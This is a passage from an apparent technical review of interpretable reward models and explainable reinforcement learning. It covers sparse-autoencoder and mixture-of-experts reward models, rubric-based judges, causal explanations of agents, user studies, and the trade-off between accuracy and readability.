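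1. They run the language model Llama 3 on 50 million passages of web text and train the autoencoder on the numbers in its middle layer at the end of each sentence. In the largest version, the list has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer.
2. They discard the upper half of the language model and freeze the part of the autoencoder that produces the features. They then use 80,000 comparisons to train the lower half, along with one weight for each feature.

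The score is the sum of each active feature's strength multiplied by its weight, so a person can list everything that contributed to it. However, 192 terms is a lot to read.

GPT-4o names the features by reading passages that activate them. Some names fit poorly. A feature called "Ethical considerations", which raises the score, responds to advice about protecting sensitive information, but also to a stock closing line that invites further questions. If this feature appears in an explanation, the reader can't tell whether ethics or politeness raised the score. Another feature, supposedly for derogatory and offensive content, responds to advice about living frugally and moving house often to avoid attention.

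The largest SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly above Skywork's 71.8. Two smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2. Replacing the pretrained feature encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the largest version's score to 68.4, so the pretrained features helped.

A later comparison was less favourable to SARM. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained several reward models on preference-700K, a mixed collection of comparisons. SARM predicted 75.72% of held-out choices, while an ordinary reward model predicted 83.52%. The ordinary model may have had an advantage because it was built on a network that other researchers had already trained to score answers.

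Sparse autoencoders can also describe a set of comparisons without training a chatbot. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called WIMHF, in which an autoencoder turns the difference between the numerical summaries of two answers into 32 features, about four of them active for each pair. GPT-5 names the features, and a logistic regression uses them to predict which answer people chose. The regression's average AUC was 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a neural reward model, so it achieved about two-thirds of that model's improvement over guessing.

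WIMHF's feature names have better support than SARM's because Movva and colleagues could compare them with people's own reasons. In one dataset, some annotators had explained why they preferred an answer. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 such explanations matched at least one feature active for that pair of answers, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. Three outside machine learning researchers also reviewed 47 features that predicted people's choices, and rated all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful.

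### Experts and routing weights

A mixture-of-experts reward model divides the score among components called experts. A small network called the router receives only the prompt and gives each expert a weight $\pi_k(x)$, with the weights adding up to 1. Each expert gives the answer its own score $r_k(x,y)$, and the final score is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k \pi_k(x)\,r_k(x,y).$$

Wang and colleagues found that standard training makes the experts nearly interchangeable. The router gives them almost equal weights, and their scores tend to rise and fall together. The team added training penalties for spreading a prompt over many experts, leaving experts unused, and having experts whose preferences correlate. With these penalties, 84.8% of the Reddit questions that the router sent most strongly to an expert came from that expert's main subject area, up from 60.8%. The table shows the percentage of held-out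 choices each model predicted.

| Reward model | Reddit | Preference-700K | LMArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.71 | 83.52 | 64.56 |
| Mixture without penalties | 72.88 | 84.82 | 61.10 |
| Mixture with penalties | 70.18 | 83.78 | 60.22 |

On LMArena, where users vote on chatbots' answers, the mixture with penalties lost more than four points. Most of that loss came from using a mixture, since the version without penalties did almost as badly. The penalties made the model easier to adapt. Retraining only the router on 50 examples of a new preference, such as humour, raised accuracy by an average of 25.81 points with the penalties and 9.57 points without them.

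Wang and colleagues named each expert by giving a language model the 20 prompts with the highest routing weights for that expert and having it describe them. One description was "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem". Five annotators with degrees in computer science or linguistics found these groups of prompts more coherent than those from the other mixtures. They also rated the descriptions higher, but that difference was not statistically significant.

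This kind of description covers the questions an expert receives but not the answers it favours. Routing weights can even point to the wrong expert.

| Expert | Routing weight | Score for A | Score for B | Weighted difference, A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 | +0.08 |
| Second | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | −0.40 |

The model prefers B by 0.32. Going by the routing weights, a reader would attribute this to the first expert, which slightly favoured A.

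In August 2026 the same team proposed a remedy called contribution contrast, or CoCo. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, measure an expert's part in a decision as

$$c_k = \pi_k(x)\,\lvert r_k(x,y_A) - r_k(x,y_B)\rvert,$$

which gives 0.08 and 0.40 in the example. For each expert, GPT-5 reads the ten pairs with the largest values and describes what the favoured answers have in common. The team also applies the three training penalties to these contributions instead of to the routing weights. The new descriptions can cover both the question and the answer, as in "Legal advice questions answered with statute citations and actionable steps".

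The CoCo model predicted 83.55% of choices on preference-700K and 68.64% on Reddit. The team didn't retest an ordinary reward model, but the one in its earlier paper scored 83.52% and 70.71%.

On the Reddit pairs with the highest values of $c_k$, the expert and the whole model preferred the same answer 92.9% of the time. In the earlier mixture, with pairs chosen by routing weight, they agreed 61.6% of the time. But high agreement is weak evidence that an expert has a distinct role. When the team trained a mixture without penalties, agreement rose to 99.8% because all the experts scored answers in nearly the same way.

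A more direct test is to remove an expert and check whether the decision changes. For CoCo, the decision changed in 7.2% of the selected Reddit pairs and 1.3% of those from preference-700K, compared with 2.2% and 0.6% for the earlier mixture. When the researchers used both methods to select pairs from a single Reddit model, routing weights did slightly better, 8.3% to 7.9%. CoCo therefore finds examples in which an expert supports the model's decision, but the decision rarely depends on that expert alone.

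### Preferences written as sentences

Written principles are already in words, so nobody has to name them. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), Arduin Findeis and colleagues compress a set of comparisons into a list of such principles. A language model reads some of the comparisons and proposes principles that would explain people's choices. A language model then uses the selected principles to predict the choices.

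Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that a list of principles is not yet a rule for making decisions. If one principle favours the more detailed answer and another the shorter one, something else has to settle the conflict. They applied the same principles in two ways, by giving the list to a language model and by taking a majority vote among the principles, and the two methods chose the same answer only 73.4% of the time. Different language models also interpreted the principles differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured in 73.0% of cases, compared with 80.5% within a single model.

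With the list, the language model correctly predicted an average of 64.5% of people's choices across three datasets. Rewriting vague principles raised this to 65.5% and raised the accuracy of majority voting from 60.7% to 64.6%. An ordinary reward model might not do much better on such data. The one Wang and colleagues trained correctly predicted 64.56% of choices on data from LMArena, which also supplied one of the three datasets, but the samples were different, so the comparison is rough.

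Rubrics are more detailed lists of criteria. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) have a language model propose criteria for one comparison at a time and revise them until a judge using them picks the preferred answer. An algorithm then selects a varied subset. After 70 comparisons, the method had about 60 criteria, which it grouped under five themes. With these rubrics, the language model Qwen3-8B scored 80.91% on RewardBench 2, compared with 78.20% for a reward model built on the same language model and trained on 26 million comparisons.

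Without any rubrics, Qwen3-8B already scored about 74.4%, so most of its ability to judge answers came from its earlier training. The result therefore doesn't mean that 70 comparisons contain as much information as 26 million. Qwen3-8B also decides how to apply each criterion, and a person can't read that step.

Other systems generate a new rubric for each prompt. *OpenRubrics* (2025) trains one model to write the rubric and another to use it to choose an answer. Poor rubrics can lower accuracy. *C2* (2026) reports that a reward model became less accurate when it used its own rubrics. C2 therefore trains on both helpful and misleading rubrics. With Qwen3-8B, C2 reached 78.5% accuracy, as high as with rubrics from a model four times larger.

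### Names and meanings

In a concept bottleneck, in SARM and in a mixture of experts, anyone who has the parts and their weights can recompute the score exactly and see how much each part added. The names given to the parts are much less certain to be accurate. Wang and colleagues tested the names by asking a small version of GPT-5 whether new examples fitted them, then comparing its answers with how the feature or expert had responded to each example. The table shows the average correlation, where 1 is a perfect match.

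| Source of the names | Preference-700K | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| SARM | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| WIMHF | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Mixture, named by routing weight | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Mixture, named by contribution contrast | 0.36 | 0.42 |

Even the best names leave out much of what the experts do. In the team's earlier mixture, one expert was described as covering technical advice on software and IT, but prompts that fitted this description tended to get less of that expert's weight (a correlation of −0.19). Language models both wrote and tested all these names, so the tests may miss errors made in the naming. Five people also rated samples from each method and gave CoCo the highest marks, but they saw only each expert's ten strongest examples, where a name is most likely to fit.

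As with reasoning shortcuts, choosing the names in advance doesn't ensure that each score measures only the named concept. A concept bottleneck also trains on overall preferences, so its "readability" score can include other information that helps predict them. Laguna and colleagues cite research on this effect, known as leakage.

An accurate name can also mislead. In the Community Alignment dataset, Movva and colleagues found that emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 34 percentage points. The examples suggested that annotators rejected these answers because sustainability had nothing to do with the questions. A reader who saw only the name might conclude that the annotators disliked environmentalism, although 75% of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model that learned the same penalty could apply it to an answer about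 reducing pollution, where sustainability is relevant.

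## How do readable models explain a decision, and do people benefit?

People usually want an explanation when an agent does something they didn't expect. A pilot who sees the drone fly level may ask why it didn't dive. A contrastive explanation answers that question by comparing what the agent did with the alternative the person has in mind.

### Comparing two plans

A reward tree makes the comparison simple, because every step in the same leaf earns the same reward. Suppose leaf $l$ has reward $r_l$, and the transition model predicts that plan A will spend $n_l(A)$ steps there and plan B will spend $n_l(B)$. The difference between the two returns is exactly

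$$G(A) - G(B) = \sum_l r_l\,[n_l(A) - n_l(B)].$$

If the planner discounts later rewards, each step counts for its discount factor instead of 1. If the transition model predicts probabilities, the step counts become averages.

Suppose the drone's tree has three leaves, and the planner is comparing two ten-step plans.

| Leaf | Reward per step | Steps in plan A | Steps in plan B | Contribution to A's lead |
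|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | −10 | 0 | 1 | +10 |
| Far from the target | −1 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Close to the target | +2 | 6 | 7 | −2 |
| **Return** | | **8** | **2** | **+6** |

Plan B would keep the drone near the target for longer, but the drone chooses plan A because plan B would take it below the altitude limit for one step.

The step counts come from the transition model and the rewards come from the preference model, so a pilot who disagrees with the choice can check each separately. If the forecast is wrong and plan B would spend that step far from the target instead of too low, plan B's return would be 11 and the drone should have chosen it. If the forecast is right, plan A has the higher return as long as the penalty for a step below the limit is more than 4. A pilot who thinks the penalty should be less than 4 has found a fault in the preference model.

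The contributions of individual leaves are easy to misread, because the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary. If every reward were 5 higher, plan A would still lead by 6, but the three contributions would change to +5, +8 and −7, and the time spent far from the target would look like the main reason for the choice. Describing the difference as a pair of exchanges avoids this problem, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change what an exchange gains or loses. Compared with plan B, plan A replaces a step spent too low with one spent far from the target, which gains 9, and a step spent close to the target with one spent far from it, which loses 3.

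In their 2022 paper, Bewley and colleagues propose treating planning as a comparison of paths through the leaves of a reward tree, but leave this for future work. They do give a readable account of one jet chase that broke the altitude limit. The reward rose over the first 16 steps as the jet closed the distance, then dropped sharply when the altitude fell below 50. This explains the flight's score but not why the planner chose it. Explaining that choice would require the forecasts for the plans the planner rejected.

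The person asking also has to choose a specific alternative plan, because "Why not descend?" specifies only one action and the return also depends on what follows. A sensible choice is the best plan the planner found that starts with a descent. If the planner never sampled such a plan, the answer should be that it didn't evaluate descending.

### Splitting the reward into named terms

Reward decomposition splits the return by the terms of the reward function instead of by leaf. In the first drone example, the reward had one term for distance and one for altitude. Descending once and then flying level gave a return of −8.7, and descending twice gave −96. The first plan scored 2.7 worse on distance and 90 better on altitude, so its return was 87.3 higher overall. Adding a constant to either term would change both plans' returns equally, so this split doesn't depend on where each term's zero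 is set.

Zoe Juozapaitis and colleagues applied the idea to model-free agents in 2019 by learning a separate value for each term. When there are many terms, an explanation can list only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. In this example, that set contains only altitude. With a model-free agent, a reader can see that altitude decided the choice but not what altitude the agent expected.

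### Chains of cause and effect

In many tasks, an action leads to reward only through several intermediate steps, which a list of rewards leaves out. Madumal, Miller and colleagues introduced the action influence model in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) to describe these steps. The model is a diagram in which arrows connect each variable to the ones it affects, and each arrow is labelled with the action that produces the effect. In the strategy game StarCraft II, for example, building supply depots makes a larger army possible, which in turn destroys more enemy units and buildings.

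A person draws the arrows between variables, and a regression program uses the agent's experience during training to learn how strongly the variables affect each other. To answer a "why" question, the system follows the arrows from the action to the rewards and reports the start and end of the chain. To answer "why not", it estimates the conditions that would have favoured the other action and reports how they differ from the current state. In one example, the agent has one supply depot and builds another instead of barracks. The model would favour barracks if the agent had three depots, so the system reports that the agent needs more depots to reach its goal of destroying enemy units and buildings.

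Because the agent is model-free and doesn't use the diagram to choose its actions, Madumal and colleagues tested whether the learned equations could predict what the agent would do next. The best version was right 94.7% of the time in a simplified StarCraft II, but only 74.2% in Taxi, 72.1% in Lunar Lander and 56.9% for a simulated walking robot. A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), combines action influence models with decision trees.

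*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) learns the arrows from data instead. For each pair of variables, a statistical test checks whether the first still helps predict the second once all the other inputs are known. If it does, the program draws an arrow from the first to the second. A small neural network predicts each variable using only the variables that point to it, and also estimates how much each arrow matters for a given action. To explain an action, the system simulates the next few steps and highlights the paths that lead from the action to a reward.

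In one test, the agent had 15 minutes to produce as many marines as possible in a StarCraft II scenario. The learned diagram showed that it built supply depots because barracks require them and because the number of depots limits the number of marines. The diagram had no arrow from workers to money, although workers collect the money in this game. Yu and colleagues conclude that the agent hadn't tried building workers often enough to discover the connection.

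The missing arrow is informative because the agent trained on experience simulated by the same model. A person drawing the diagram would probably have included the arrow, and the explanations would then have relied on a relationship the agent had not learned. However, only the arrows are readable, because neural networks still determine how much one variable changes another. Since the agent is Dyna-style, the diagram describes only what shaped its policy.

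*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) also learns causal diagrams, but for agents that are already trained. In MicroRTS, a small strategy game, the variables are counts, such as each side's number of barracks. The system estimates how changing one count would affect another with the rest held fixed, and draws an arrow only if at least 97.5% of its estimates of that effect have the same sign. The method works only if no important variable is missing. The researchers had to include elapsed time, because events that tend to happen at the same stage of a game could otherwise look like causes of each other. They describe the diagrams as surrogates for the agent's behaviour and do not claim that they show its internal reasoning.

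### Rules in the user's own words

An explanation is also of little use if the person doesn't understand its terms. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) lets the user supply the vocabulary. The user names concepts such as "skull on the left" and provides examples, and a classifier learns to recognise each concept in the agent's states. The agent's model can be a black box, as long as the system can run it to simulate what different actions would do.

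The user then proposes an alternative plan. If the plan fails, the system finds the action that failed and lists the concepts that were absent at the time. It then tries the same action in similar states and rules out any listed concept that is absent when the action succeeds. It needs to find only one missing precondition, not all of them. In a modified version of Montezuma's Revenge, the system could explain that the explorer can't move left because a skull is there.

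If the alternative plan works but costs more, the system searches for a small set of concepts that explains the extra cost. In the same game, the agent's plan costs 20, while attacking when a skull is on the left costs at least 500.

Sreedharan and colleagues also calculate how confident the system should be in each rule. Suppose the classifiers make no mistakes and a concept is present in 95% of all states. Finding it in one more state where the action succeeds is weak evidence that it is a precondition, and multiplies the odds by only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. For a concept present in 10% of states, the same observation multiplies the odds by 10. In one Montezuma's Revenge test, the correct concept was so common that its probability reached only 0.51, although the system had eliminated every other candidate after about 100 samples. The system identified the correct precondition or cost in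 every case tested. If it eliminates every concept on the list, it reports that the user's vocabulary is incomplete.

### Changing the environment until the agent behaves as expected

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues, 2022) starts from the behaviour a person expected. The system changes the model of the environment, retrains the agent in the changed version, and checks whether it now acts as expected. The change that produces the expected behaviour is the explanation.

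In one example, an observer expects a taxi to drive straight to its passenger, but it goes somewhere else first. The system first lets the taxi drive through walls, and the retrained taxi still makes the detour. When the system then removes the need for fuel, the taxi drives straight to the passenger. The explanation is that the taxi had to refuel, which the observer didn't know.

The system can, for example, ignore part of the state, remove an action's preconditions or some of its effects, or assume that an action with uncertain results always has the same result. The method therefore covers more situations than a search for missing preconditions, and it also works for model-free agents. But each attempt can require new training, and ten possible changes give 1,023 combinations. More than one change might also produce the expected behaviour. Moving the fuel station next to the passenger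 could also remove the detour, so the first successful change isn't necessarily the most useful explanation.

### Right about the world, wrong about the agent

An explanation can describe the environment correctly and still give the wrong reason for a decision. Suppose a drone with a neural policy has learned to avoid descending over dark ground, because the ground was dark wherever it flew too low in training. At 52 metres over a dark field, it flies level. A symbolic model of the simulator correctly predicts that a descent would end at 47 metres, below the altitude limit, so the explanation based on that model gives altitude as the reason. An engineer could test this explanation by placing the drone over the same field at 80 metres. If it still flies level, altitude wasn't the only reason for its decision.

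This problem affects some methods more than others. For a planner that ranks plans by a reward tree, the table of leaf contributions contains the numbers that produced the ranking. Finkelstein and colleagues' method tests whether a change to the environment alters the behaviour, but it tests a retrained agent, which may have learned a different strategy. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the agent makes sound decisions according to its model. Their rules show why the user's plan is worse, whether or not the agent ever evaluated that plan. They also warn that explanations built from a user's own concepts can easily reinforce what the user already believes.

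Checking how often a symbolic copy chooses the same action as the agent isn't enough to show that the copy reliably explains the agent's behavior. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted simple models to the actions of trained neural policies. For one Lunar Lander agent, a decision tree chose the same action in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of the agent's return. A logistic regression agreed less often, in 73.0% of states, but earned 198.4% of the return. Neither copy would be a reliable guide to how the original agent lands.

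### Do people understand the agent better?

A faithful explanation can still fail if people can't use it, so several researchers have tested explanations on people. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) used pictures instead of symbols, but it is one of the few studies that use a model-based agent's own kind of world model. It added a "reverse world model" to a Dreamer agent. Given an action and the state it should lead to, the reverse model predicts what the state before the action would have looked like.

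The agents had learned to make coffee in a game kitchen, using ingredients such as lava. The researchers then removed, moved or blocked an object, which made the agents fail or waste time. All participants saw a video and four snapshots of the attempt. One group also saw a picture of what the agent had expected at each of those moments. Participants had to identify what had changed by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions, so a random guess would be right one time in 16.

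The table compares this study with three others.

| Study | Participants | Task | Result with the explanation | Result in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madumal and colleagues | 120 in four groups | Predict the agent's next action | 10.90 points out of 16 | 8.53 with no explanation |
| Sreedharan and colleagues | 48 | Solve a puzzle themselves | 44 seconds | 134 seconds with a saliency map |
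| Singh and colleagues | 70 | Find what made the agent fail | 65% correct | 27% with no pictures of what the agent expected |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 | Predict what happens next in the game | 8 of 8 correct | 4 of 8 with feature scores |

Madumal and colleagues provide the best evidence that explanations help people predict an agent. Participants watched clips of StarCraft II and could ask why the agent had or hadn't taken an action. They then predicted its next action in eight new clips, earning two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know". The group without explanations scored barely more than the 8 points they would have earned by answering "I don't know" every time. If "I don't know" counts as wrong, participants given causal explanations got about 5.5 of the eight predictions right, compared with 4.2 for those given none.

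Participants who learned only which variables were relevant to an action scored 8.97, significantly lower than the causal group. Those who saw a more detailed version of the causal diagram scored 10.20, which was higher than the group with no explanation, but not significantly so. The extra detail therefore didn't help, although the difference between the two causal versions could be due to chance.

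Sreedharan and colleagues measured whether people learned the rules of a task. Participants played a version of Sokoban, a box-pushing game, in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing any boxes. When they broke this rule, one group saw the missing precondition in words, and the other saw a saliency map that highlighted parts of the screen, including the switch. The large difference between the groups is unsurprising, because a sentence stating the rule helps much more directly than a highlighted region. No group played without an explanation, and participants didn't have to predict what an agent would do.

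Singh and colleagues' result depended on the kind of change. When an essential object had moved, 86% of participants with the extra pictures identified the problem, compared with 33% without them. When the missing object wasn't essential to the recipe, only 27% with the pictures and 3% without them did. The researchers had trained the agents in a fixed environment so that any change would confuse them. The expected scene therefore looked much like the original kitchen, and participants could find the difference by comparing the two pictures. This helps people diagnose a failure, but an agent trained in varied kitchens might not predict such a definite scene. The researchers suggest that people could also use the pictures to rearrange the environment and correct the agent's behaviour, but they didn't test this.

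Zhang and colleagues' participants were experienced strategy game players, and the researchers present the result as exploratory. Participants with feature scores could look back at earlier states, unlike those with the causal diagram, so the two conditions differed in more than the explanation. Two arrows showing two types of unit reducing each other's numbers confused one participant, who understood them as a trade-off only after the experimenter explained.

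Other recent studies use different tests. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), participants saw why a group of agents had failed a task on one map, then predicted what would happen on another. This is a good test of understanding because participants can't just repeat the explanation. Participants did better with the paper's explanations than with a baseline that described each agent separately. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) tests whether people can identify an agent's goal.

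Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to work out which action a decision tree would choose in Ms. Pac-Man. The tree tested unnamed features from a neural network, with values such as 6909.615, so participants could follow it correctly without understanding anything about the game. It is unclear which tree the study used, because the questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the tree in the paper starts by testing feature 13.

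### Explaining what the agent is trying to achieve

All these studies concern actions or their effects, but testing whether people understand a reward function requires different questions. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) proposes two kinds of measure. One tests what people know about the reward's features, such as whether altitude counts more than distance in the drone's reward. The other tests whether they can infer behaviour, such as which of two flights the drone would choose. Someone who knows that both features matter but misjudges the trade-off between them could pass the first test and fail the second.

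A complete explanation may also be too much to absorb. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2023) reports experiments that explain rewards at different levels of detail. It predicts people's workload from an explanation's complexity, and their understanding from how much the explanation distorts the reward.

For the drone, the shortest useful explanation might be "stay above the limit". It is easy to remember and explains why plan A beats plan B, but it can't rank two flights that both stay above the limit. The full three-leaf tree can rank them but is harder to remember, and a 17-leaf tree like the one for the jet chase would be harder still. The right level of detail depends on whether the reader is an operator who needs to anticipate the next manoeuvre or an engineer looking for errors in the reward.

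### Satisfaction and trust

People can like an explanation without learning from it. Sreedharan and colleagues tested preference separately from performance. In 19 of 20 responses about failed plans, participants chose the explanation that named a missing precondition over one that only identified the failed action. In 16 of 20 responses about costly plans, they chose the explanation that used concepts over a list of each step's cost. This suggests people value a reason even when a shorter answer is available. Yet they rated the completeness of the explanations they chose at only 3.47 and 3.21 out of 5.

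In Madumal and colleagues' study, participants who received causal explanations predicted the agent's behavior better, but their trust ratings weren't significantly higher. The researchers suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent before they trust it, or that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player. In the second case, the result would be good, because an explanation that reveals an agent's weakness should lower people's trust.

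Singh and colleagues found that participants who saw the extra pictures had higher satisfaction, higher trust and lower mental workload, with no significant difference in the time they took. But these participants had just watched an agent fail four times, so their higher trust may reflect a better understanding of the failures or just a more helpful error report. Zhang and colleagues' participants also rated their trust highly, averaging above 4 out of 5, but the study had no comparable ratings for another method.

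None of these four studies gave participants a plausible but false explanation to see whether they would notice. Such a test would be especially useful for the post-hoc methods. In the example of the drone over dark ground, the altitude explanation would probably satisfy most pilots and increase their trust, but they would still be surprised when the drone did not descend from 80 metres.

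## How much accuracy does a readable model cost?

An explanation is of little use if the model behind it predicts badly. Many researchers assume that readable models must lose some accuracy, because a short equation or small tree can express fewer patterns than a large neural network. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, illustrated this assumption in 2016 with a chart showing performance falling as methods became easier to explain.

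Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that the chart had no units and no data behind it. She calls the necessary trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, but her claim applies mainly to structured data, where each column already holds a meaningful quantity such as a person's age. She argues that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on such data.

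One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, yet three rules about age, sex and past offences were about as accurate on data from one Florida county. COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, so this is only weak evidence about neural networks. Rudin's work on New York City's electrical grid is more relevant. Algorithms for predicting failures differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set, but reading the models helped her team find mistakes in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

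Rudin also gives a general reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. When data are limited, many different models fit them almost equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set and suspects that a large Rashomon set usually contains a readable model, though her argument doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it.

Tests on tables of data broadly support her. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* compared seven additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input, with seven common machine learning models on 20 data sets, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 data sets, but only against one another. Symbolic regression and a type of additive model were best at predicting numbers, but no method was consistently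 ahead at choosing between two categories.

These results don't automatically apply to transition models, because a transition model may have to work from images and the agent collects its own data as it learns.

### Two sources of error

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, show how both sides can be right. They treat readability as a restriction on learning, which forces the algorithm to choose from a smaller set of models. The error of the chosen model then has two parts:

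$$R(\hat h) = \underbrace{\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(\hat h) - \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of available models, $R(h)$ is the error of model $h$ on new data, and $\hat h$ is the model that training selects.

Approximation error is the error of the best model in the set. More data cannot reduce it, and removing models from the set either raises it or leaves it unchanged. Estimation error arises because a learner with limited data can't be sure which model is best. In the worst case it shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{C/m}$, where $C$ measures the flexibility of the set and $m$ is the number of examples. A smaller set is usually less flexible, so it often has less estimation error. Restricting the set to readable models therefore reduces accuracy only when the approximation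 error this adds exceeds the estimation error it removes.

Suppose an engineer's short equation for the drone's altitude leaves out one effect of the wind. The equation's average error is $0.10 + 1/\sqrt{m}$ metres after $m$ recorded steps. A large network can represent the wind almost perfectly but needs more data, so its error is $0.01 + 10/\sqrt{m}$. A second equation that includes the missing effect has an error of $0.01 + 1/\sqrt{m}$.

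| Recorded steps | Equation with a missing effect | Neural network | Complete equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 m | 1.01 m | 0.11 m |
| 10,000 | 0.11 m | 0.11 m | 0.02 m |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 m | 0.02 m | 0.01 m |

The incomplete equation is more accurate than the network with little data, but the network matches it at 10,000 steps and is more accurate after that. The complete equation is more accurate than the network throughout, although the difference shrinks to about a centimetre.

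The Pong experiment with PoE-World's small programs followed a similar pattern. PPO was behind at first and far ahead in the end, but the two agents differed in more than readability.

Dziugaite and colleagues analyse classification, and their bound describes the worst case, so a trained model can generalise much better than the bound. If a flexible set contains a nearly perfect model, its estimation error may also shrink in proportion to $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt{m}$, so a network could become more accurate than an imperfect equation with fewer samples than the table shows.

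*Learning regime-dependent governing equations* (Mitrai, Liu and Sanoja, 2026) gives an example of approximation error. Its data came from one equation inside a circle and another outside it. A single sparse equation could not represent this switch, and neither could two trees that could split the data only once, along a straight line. The errors of all three stayed the same however much data they received. The paper's own method, a tree with equations in its tests and leaves, kept improving with more data. From 100 points it recovered both equations exactly and placed the boundary at 2.54 instead of 2.5. All four models are readable, so the persistent errors came from unsuitable forms. A deeper ordinary tree would have followed the circle more closely, but with many more leaves to read.

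### The cost in computing time

A readable model can also be harder to find. For example, a robot might be able to enter a room when any one of three sets of conditions holds. Under a standard assumption about the limits of computing, no fast algorithm can always learn a rule of this kind and write it as three sets of conditions.

A fast algorithm exists if it is allowed to write the same rule as one long list of requirements, each of which the robot can meet in up to three ways. With 20 yes-or-no facts, there are 64,000 candidate requirements, so the answer can be too long to read. The known guarantee for learning it also requires more examples. In this case, insisting on the readable form reduces the data needed but takes more computing time.

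Billa and colleagues found that methods that explicitly search for small models took significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". Rudin accepts that readable models can take more computation and expert effort, but argues that when the stakes are high, the consequences of a flawed model outweigh that extra work.

### Choosing from the Pareto front

Symbolic regression produces equations of different lengths, and the user chooses among them. An equation is on the Pareto front if no other candidate is shorter without being less accurate, or more accurate without being longer.

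Rudin describes an explicit rule for choosing from the front. It selects the model with the smallest value of

$$\text{training error} + \lambda \times \text{size},$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of one more term, rule or leaf. In a classification task, $\lambda = 0.01$ means giving up one percentage point of training accuracy to make the model one term shorter.

Suppose a search returns six equations that predict the drone's next altitude, each with its error in metres. The engineer also measures each equation's error on flights the search did not use.

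| Terms | Training error | Error on new flights | Score with λ = 0.05 | Score with λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.60 | **0.90** |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.23 | **0.40** | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 1.57 |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 2.50 |

The three-term equation is not on the front, because the two-term equation is shorter and more accurate. Going from two terms to four reduces the training error by 0.15 metres per added term, but going from four to seven reduces it by only 0.01 metres per added term. The rule selects the four-term equation for any $\lambda$ between 0.0125 and 0.15, so the engineer doesn't need to choose $\lambda$ precisely.

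Training error alone is a poor guide. The equations with seven and 12 terms are longer than the four-term equation and have higher error on new flights, so they drop off the front. Up to four terms, each equation on the front is more accurate than the one before. Beyond that, extra terms fit chance patterns in the training data, so the engineer loses no accuracy on new flights by stopping at four.

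Mitrai and colleagues chose the complexity of their circular boundary by varying the maximum number of terms in it. Error on new data was lowest with two terms, the number in the true boundary. Without a limit on terms, the method could return a different boundary that fitted the training points equally well.

### Symbolic and neural models for training an agent

*Model-based Policy Optimization using Symbolic World Model* (Gorodetskiy, Mironov and Panov, 2024) compares equations with neural transition models for training an agent. A transformer, a type of neural network, generates candidate equations for each state variable from recorded steps. An optimiser tunes the constants, and the system keeps the equation with the smallest error. A model-free algorithm called SAC then trains a policy entirely on steps predicted by the equations.

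The symbolic agent needed less real experience than SAC alone or Dreamer-v3 to balance a pendulum and to reach targets with a two-link arm. In the car-parking task, it learned faster than Dreamer-v3 but about as fast as SAC alone and MBPO, which trains its policy in a similar way but with a neural transition model. This tie is more informative than the lead over Dreamer-v3, because Dreamer-v3 has to learn its own state representation and reward predictor, while the symbolic agent received the true reward function and, in some tasks, a hand-written conversion of the observations into more convenient variables. Each result is an average of only three runs.

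The equations resembled the true physics only when the researchers had trained the transformer on the same environment beforehand. For the pendulum, it then wrote the exact law for the next rotation speed:

$$\dot\theta' = \text{clip}\big(\dot\theta + 0.05\,(15\sin\theta + 3\,\text{clip}(u, 2)),\ 8\big)$$

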